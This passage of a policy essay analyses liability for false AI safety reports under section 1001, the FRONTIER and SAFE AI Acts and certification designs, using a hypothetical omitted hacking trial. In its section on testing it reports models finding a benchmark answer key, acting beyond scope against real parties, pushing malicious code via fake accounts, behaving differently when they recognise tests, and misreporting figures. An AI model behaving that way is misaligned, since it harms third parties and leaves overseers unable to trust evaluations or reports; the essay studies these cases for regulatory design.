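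The people who sign would thus know less than the people who don't. To compensate, the bill gives outside assessors access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and fines a very large developer that refuses its assessor access. An assessor must also tell the department within seven days if it determines that an earlier statement in the company's response is no longer accurate or is materially misleading. Such an assessor at Cruise might have reported the dragging when the company did not, but only if someone had told the assessor about it.

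An assessor can ask for every test log, but may not know about a test that an engineer ran but never logged. An engineer who lied to the assessor would not violate any of the bill's provisions aimed at individuals. Prosecutors might still charge him under section 1001 with causing a false statement, because the assessor would unknowingly repeat the lie in a federal report.

The developer also chooses and pays the people who check it. The bill bars shared financial interests between a developer and its auditor, as well as fees that depend on the audit's results. The department would write further rules on assessors' independence. These precautions are sensible given Rice and Weber's finding that companies were less likely to disclose weak controls if they paid their auditors more for non-audit work.

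### Prison for defying an order

The FRONTIER Act includes prison terms for violating certain orders from the commerce secretary, but not for making false statements. If the secretary found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict it. Anyone who willfully violated the order, or willfully directed, induced or procured a violation, could face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation.

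The words "directs, induces, or procures" are clearly meant for executives, who seldom type the command that keeps a model running. Engineers would also be at risk, because an order would bind anyone who had actual notice of it and acted together with the developer. Violating the order could bring a civil fine of up to $10 million a day.

An executive who hid a dangerous test result from the department could receive up to five years in prison under section 1001 if she had a duty to disclose it. If she disclosed the result and then defied the resulting emergency order, she could receive up to ten. Defying the order is probably the worse act, and it is much easier to detect. But the secretary needs some evidence of danger to issue an order, and much of that evidence would come from the company. The difference in penalties therefore gives an executive determined to keep a model running a reason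 to hide evidence rather than disclose it and disobey an order.

The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted. States could still have enforced their general laws, such as New York's ban on filing documents known to be false, but the bill would probably have blocked a new version of SB 1047's signed certification.

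### The bills of December 2026

By early December, Congress had three major frontier AI proposals to consider: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could again require a developer's executives to sign.

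All the duties that Hashim and colleagues describe fall on companies, and their comparison does not mention certification by a developer's officers or criminal penalties for those officers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties and emergency powers, but also does not mention personal liability. Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors, says in the release that the bill is designed so that safety "never depends on a company's promise".

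The proposals would still affect how easily prosecutors could use existing law against individuals. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. An executive who lied in the application would have trouble arguing that the lie was immaterial.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The government would then depend less on what executives choose to report and be more likely to catch a lie. A higher chance of being caught can deter lying without the drawbacks of a heavier penalty. However, most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

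The SAFE AI Act would also set government safety standards, whereas the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal ones. This difference matters for any future certification because a regulator can test an executive's claim that her company meets a government standard. If she instead certifies that the company followed its own framework, the company can make the certification safer to sign by writing a vaguer framework. Rohit Chopra objected to the Facebook order for a similar reason.

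Frontier developers may have external safety auditors before any of these bills passes. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given developers until December 31 to hire them.

The table compares the proposals that say most clearly who signs and who pays.

| Proposal | Who signs or certifies | Penalty for a false statement | Criminal penalty for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
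| SB 1047, perjury version | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Prosecution of the signer | Perjury |
| SB 1047, final version | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Civil | None |
| Anthropic's framework | The company, which also names a responsible officer | Civil | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Outside auditor and assessor | Fine on the developer | For willfully violating an emergency order |

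### The accusation against Jensen Huang

Existing law can put executives at legal risk when they personally speak for their companies. In early December 2026, committees in both houses of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, about the suspected diversion of the company's chips to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Developers use Nvidia's chips to train AI models.

Earlier in the year, Huang had told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed him about this at a Senate hearing on December 3. Afterwards, she said he had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and sought a referral to the Justice Department. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang told lawmakers he had not known chips were being diverted. Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, accused him of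 "very willful blindness".

No court has ruled on these accusations, and a referral from a member of Congress does not oblige prosecutors to act. To bring a case, they would have to identify a particular false answer to Congress, because the remark to Bloomberg was not a statement to the government. A false answer at a committee hearing could fall under section 1001 or, if he was under oath, the perjury statute.

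The word "counted" could raise the same problem as Bronston's answer about Swiss bank accounts, because Huang might have meant that he personally inspected the chips, that his staff did, or that the company's shipping records were consistent. Prosecutors would have to show what he meant, that it was untrue and that he knew it. Mast's phrase also has a narrower meaning in court than in a hearing, because failing to ask whether the chips were being diverted would not be enough.

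Prosecutors would at least know who made the statement. If Nvidia had sent Congress the same claim in an unsigned report, prosecutors would first have had to find out who decided to include it.

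## A worked case of an inaccurate safety report from an AI developer

Jensen Huang made his disputed remark himself, but a safety report about an AI model normally passes through several people before a company files it. The following case is hypothetical.

A frontier developer wants to release a new model, and a federal agency must decide whether to allow it. On its form, the agency asks for the results of all tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer has run 40 trials to see whether the model can break into a simulated corporate network without human help. The model failed in 39 of them and succeeded in one, in which an engineer gave it more time and better tools.

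The engineer sent the log to his manager. The manager suspected that the simulated network had been set up incorrectly, judged the trial unreliable and left it out of the results table without repeating it. An AI system drafted the report from that table, including the sentence "Testing found no dangerous capability". The manager checked the draft, and an executive who had never heard of the engineer's trial approved it. The engineer did not see the report. A few months after the company filed the report, the agency repeated his trial and the model broke in again.

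### Who would be liable

Section 1001, the criminal false-statements statute, already applies to the staff of AI developers. Suppose the agency has also copied the other three instruments: the NRC's deliberate-misconduct rule, the British senior managers' duty and the section 302 certification from Sarbanes-Oxley.

The manager is the most likely defendant under section 1001. But if he thought the trial was unreliable, he did not know the sentence was false. Concealment would be the stronger charge, because the form asked for all results and he knew one was missing. Prosecutors would still have to prove that he used a "trick, scheme, or device" and knew that leaving the trial out was unlawful. The engineer recorded the result accurately and had no part in the report, and the executive did not know about the trial, so neither committed the offense.

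The deliberate-misconduct rule makes it easier to hold the manager liable, because he knew that the report was incomplete and the agency would not have to convince a jury. He could reply that he thought an unreliable trial was immaterial, but that would not help him much if he knowingly ignored a company procedure that told staff to report every excluded trial. The executive would again avoid liability because the rule requires actual knowledge.

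Her position is worse under the senior managers' duty. The company broke the agency's reporting requirement, so if she was responsible for safety reporting, the dispute would be over whether she took reasonable steps. She let a manager discard a result on his own authority, and she approved an AI-written report without asking what source the system had used. Unless she had good reason to rely on that process, she would probably lose.

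Suppose she also signed a certification. She could truthfully state that, based on her knowledge, the report was accurate. But her statement that she had designed a system to bring her such information would probably be wrong, though she would be criminally liable only if she knew it was. The manager would be in more trouble if he had signed a sub-certification that his table was complete.

| Instrument | Engineer | Manager | Executive |
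|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1001 | Not liable | Liable only if prosecutors prove a willful lie or concealment | Not liable |
| Deliberate-misconduct rule | Not liable | Probably liable if he knowingly ignored a procedure; otherwise arguable | Not liable |
| Senior managers' duty | Not covered | Not covered, though conduct rules might apply | Probably liable |
| Signed certification | Not liable | Exposed if he signed a false sub-certification | Protected on accuracy, exposed on her reporting system |

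The manager's liability depends mostly on what he believed. Investigators could check whether he wrote down his reasons at the time, and whether he had ever discarded a trial in which the model failed. If he questioned the setup only when the result was alarming, a jury might doubt that he was really worried about reliability.

The engineer is safe under all four instruments, but none of them gives him much reason to ask whether his result reached the agency.

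### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the manager had emailed the log to the executive with a note calling the trial unreliable, and she had read it. She could then be guilty under section 1001, but only if she disbelieved the note. Under the deliberate-misconduct rule, she would have known that the report was incomplete. In her certification, the qualifier "based on my knowledge" would no longer excuse the omission. Reading the email therefore makes her worse off under these three instruments unless she discloses the trial or has someone repeat it. Avoiding the email would not have protected her under the senior managers' duty, because she already faced liability for not having found out about the trial.

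Suppose she knew nothing, as before, but the report contained the phrase "no conclusive evidence of a dangerous capability". One success in 40 trials is arguably not conclusive, so the phrase may be literally true. A false-statement charge would be difficult after *Thompson*, although the concealment clause could still apply because the form asked for every result. The phrase would offer less protection under the other three instruments, since they cover incomplete or misleading information or require a sound reporting process. The FRONTIER Act's ban on conveying a "false impression" would also cover the phrase if it appeared in a published transparency report, but only the developer would pay the penalty.

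It would matter who chose the word "conclusive". If the AI system wrote "no evidence" and the manager inserted "conclusive", the edit suggests that he had the engineer's trial in mind. If the AI system chose the word because it is common in such reports, the word is not evidence of what anybody knew.

If the company had filed the original report only with a state, section 1001 would ordinarily not apply, and the other three instruments would apply only if the state had adopted them. Even signing under penalty of perjury would not make the executive liable, because she did not know the report was false. The manager, who might face five years in prison for lying to a federal agency, might face no criminal penalty for making the same statement in an unsworn state filing.

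### Why a false claim about AI is hard to prove

In the hypothetical, the agency could repeat the trial. Real disputes are likely to be harder to resolve because a test result depends heavily on how the test was set up. The British government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, disclosed that it had misconfigured one hacking test, making it impossible to solve. A developer that relied on such a test could honestly report that its model had failed.

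A test's setup can also make a model look more capable than it is. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of web research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. The manager therefore had some reason to suspect a surprising success, but he was wrong to act on that suspicion without repeating the trial.

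Repeating a test matters because models do not behave the same way every time. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If each run had the same 21% chance of such behavior, ten independent runs would miss it about 10% of the time.

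Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a useful way to decide which claims a test can support. One valid success shows that a model *can* do something under test conditions, so the engineer's trial contradicts "no dangerous capability" even though the other 39 trials found nothing. A test gives much weaker support to a claim about how *often* the model will do it in ordinary use, particularly if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

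In the example, a model schemes, or secretly works against its instructions, in 5% of tests. Its developer claims that the rate after release will be no more than 10%. If the model suppresses the behavior during tests and the true rate is 20 percentage points higher, the rate after release is 5% + 20% = 25%. An executive who saw accurate test results could therefore certify the 10% claim in good faith even though the true rate was 2.5 times the claimed maximum.

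The numbers in that example are invented, but models do often recognize tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. A developer therefore cannot rule out the problem by searching a model's answers for remarks about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also acknowledges this limitation.

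It is less clear how much recognition changes the results, or in which direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The share of runs in which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and the author calls it very tentative.

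Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. The two OpenAI researchers studied how six models, working as agents, responded to warnings and restrictions. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its performance, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

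XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. When experts with access to the same incident disagree, a prosecutor could hardly prove that an executive knew which explanation was right.

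### Judgments and automated drafts

The parts of a safety report that matter most to the public are often judgments. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, saw additional confidential material and concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this rating (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were so easy that they could not distinguish between advanced models, so the company had relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

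METR's criticism does not imply that Anthropic lied. "Very low" is an opinion, and it is hard to punish someone for a sincere opinion. But the size of the survey is a fact, and a regulator that knows the size can decide how much weight to give the opinion.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of a different risk, catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from very low to low. It attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that senior people inside the company had argued on both sides, and the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. If an executive had certified either rating, investigators could have found colleagues who disagreed with her.

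In the same August report, Anthropic also corrected a factual mistake. For eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February report. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic retrospectively raised its February risk rating. An engineer can check a claim that filters run on all traffic, unlike a claim that the risk is very low.

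Smaller mistakes are common in long technical reports. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows that the company corrected one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6% four days after the date of its first listed changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that the company removed a quotation in April because a different model had produced it. Neither error looks material. A rule that punished people for every inaccurate sentence would discourage such corrections without making anyone safer.

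Automated drafting can also introduce errors. Fable 5.2, peralice found, sometimes described its solutions using numbers that differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to matter. If a model did this while drafting a regulatory report, it could give an executive a false figure even though no employee had lied.

According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Anthropic, under time pressure, also used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating Opus 4.6, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own results.

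Suppose instead that the manager had included the engineer's trial in his table and the AI system had dropped it. If nobody noticed, no person would have known the report was false, so no individual would be liable under section 1001, and the company probably wouldn't be either. To penalize the company, the agency would need an accuracy rule like the NRC's section 50.9.

AI systems could also reduce the problem of divided knowledge. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August report misrepresented or omitted anything. The model's review, completed in 24 minutes, described the draft as largely faithful but one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism. A system with similar access might have found the engineer's log and sent it to the executive, making it much harder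 for the executive to plead ignorance.

### Four ways to design the certification

If executives certify facts and procedures rather than safety itself, an AI developer's certification should state how many trials the company ran, which tools and how much time the model had, which trials the company excluded and why, and whether the model showed signs of recognizing the test. The manager would then have had to list the engineer's trial or create a false record. This also gives companies a reason to keep complete records, because an executive risks liability by certifying a number that her staff cannot reconstruct.

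The design could become a formality if companies choose easy tests and describe them accurately, or if they answer the form's question but leave out the information that would make the answer useful. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. The report links awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, but cheema argues that it offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

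Procedures can also fail without the signer knowing. Anthropic discovered only through a large retrospective review that models had unintended internet access during one evaluation, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). An executive who had certified before the review that the evaluation ran offline would have made a false statement in good faith.

Certified facts also go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A regulator could require the same of executives. For example, a certification that a model cannot break into a network without help would lapse if the company gave the model better tools.

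It would also help if companies certified predictions that a regulator could check later. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take conversations from real use, have a new model write its own replies, and estimate how often it will misbehave. After release, the regulator could compare the estimate with what happened. One wrong prediction would not prove dishonesty, but the regulator would have reason to question a company whose estimates were always too low.

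A signed acknowledgment of known gaps, modeled on New York's option to admit noncompliance with its cybersecurity rule, rewards executives for disclosing a weakness before someone else finds it. In the hypothetical, the executive could have written that one trial had succeeded and nobody had repeated it. But she could do so only if she knew about the trial, and she might prefer not to ask if the agency treated every acknowledgment as a reason to delay release. The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessors to describe the limits of their assessments. The developer should have to do the same, because it knows about gaps that an assessor might never find.

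Companies will probably submit a standard paragraph saying that tests are imperfect and may not reflect real use. This is true of every model, so the agency would learn nothing from it. The agency should instead use the form to ask for each specific gap, when staff discovered it, and what the company plans to do about it.

Attaching dissenting technical views to the report would help the engineer most directly. The company would invite the staff who ran the tests to read the draft and add a signed page, which the executive could answer but not edit. The engineer could have written, "In one trial, with more time and better tools, the model broke into the network". Managers would have a reason to repeat a doubtful trial before filing, because otherwise they would have to defend their decision not to repeat it to the agency. The signed page would also give the dissenter better protection than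 Prasoon Goyal had at Davis-Besse, since his emails warned his colleagues but not the regulator.

Anthropic (2025) set a partial precedent when it showed the redacted passages of its pilot risk report to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In the review of the August 2026 report, Mythos 5 objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an especially informative incident. Sensitive dissent can be useful even if it isn't published. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacted a published report would have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

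A company could undermine this design by making dissent bad for people's careers and then presenting the lack of objections as agreement. Staff might also submit dozens of minor objections to protect themselves, which would bury the important ones. The regulator could limit each objection to a specific claim and the evidence against it, and occasionally interview engineers who had not objected. Outside reviewers are less exposed to internal pressure, but the developer often pays them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment.

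Under the remaining design, one named officer has the authority to stop a release. She benefits from looking for bad news early, while she can still act on it. With this authority, the executive in the hypothetical could have delayed the release for a week and told the engineer to repeat the trial. Without it, she might have learned the truth and had no options other than signing or resigning.

The officer's authority to stop a release means little if the chief executive can replace her for using it, or if her bonus depends on releasing the model on time. It also depends on the threshold for using it. The Next Web notes that in its August report, Anthropic changed one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. There may be good reasons for such a change, but if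 a company can reword the threshold, its officer may never have to stop a release. A regulator could ask how often she has delayed a release and whether anyone overruled her, though she may have had no reason to delay one if the company's models are safe.

Certified facts and attached dissent would probably have helped most in this case, because either could have brought the engineer's trial to the agency's attention even if the executive had asked no questions. The other two designs depend on the executive finding out about the trial, so they become more useful once the engineer has a way to tell her.

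### The scapegoat objection

A company could name a safety officer, give her too few staff and too little time, and dismiss her when something goes wrong. The directors who set the release date would keep their jobs, and the agency might accept her dismissal as reform. AI testing is uncertain enough that after a disaster almost any earlier judgment about a model can look careless, which makes her easier to blame. Good candidates might refuse the job, leaving it to people who care less about safety or understand it less well.

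The reply is that companies can find a scapegoat without a named officer. Prosecutors already charge mostly middle managers, and in the hypothetical only the manager is at serious risk under section 1001. He may have discarded the trial because the executive's schedule left no time to repeat it. Naming the executive in advance moves some responsibility to the person who controlled the schedule.

This reply works only if the named person has real power. The objection is right that an officer would be a scapegoat if she could not see raw test results, speak privately to engineers or delay a release. The regulator should check her authority when the company appoints her, not after an accident. It should judge her by what was reasonable at the time and keep a record of any request for staff or time that the company refused. Naming her should not protect anyone else, so a chief executive who refused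 those requests could still be liable.

Companies may also blame the AI system that drafted the report. An agency could prevent this by requiring a person to adopt the text before filing it. The executive would then have to explain what she did to check the draft, though she would not be guilty of a lie she knew nothing about.
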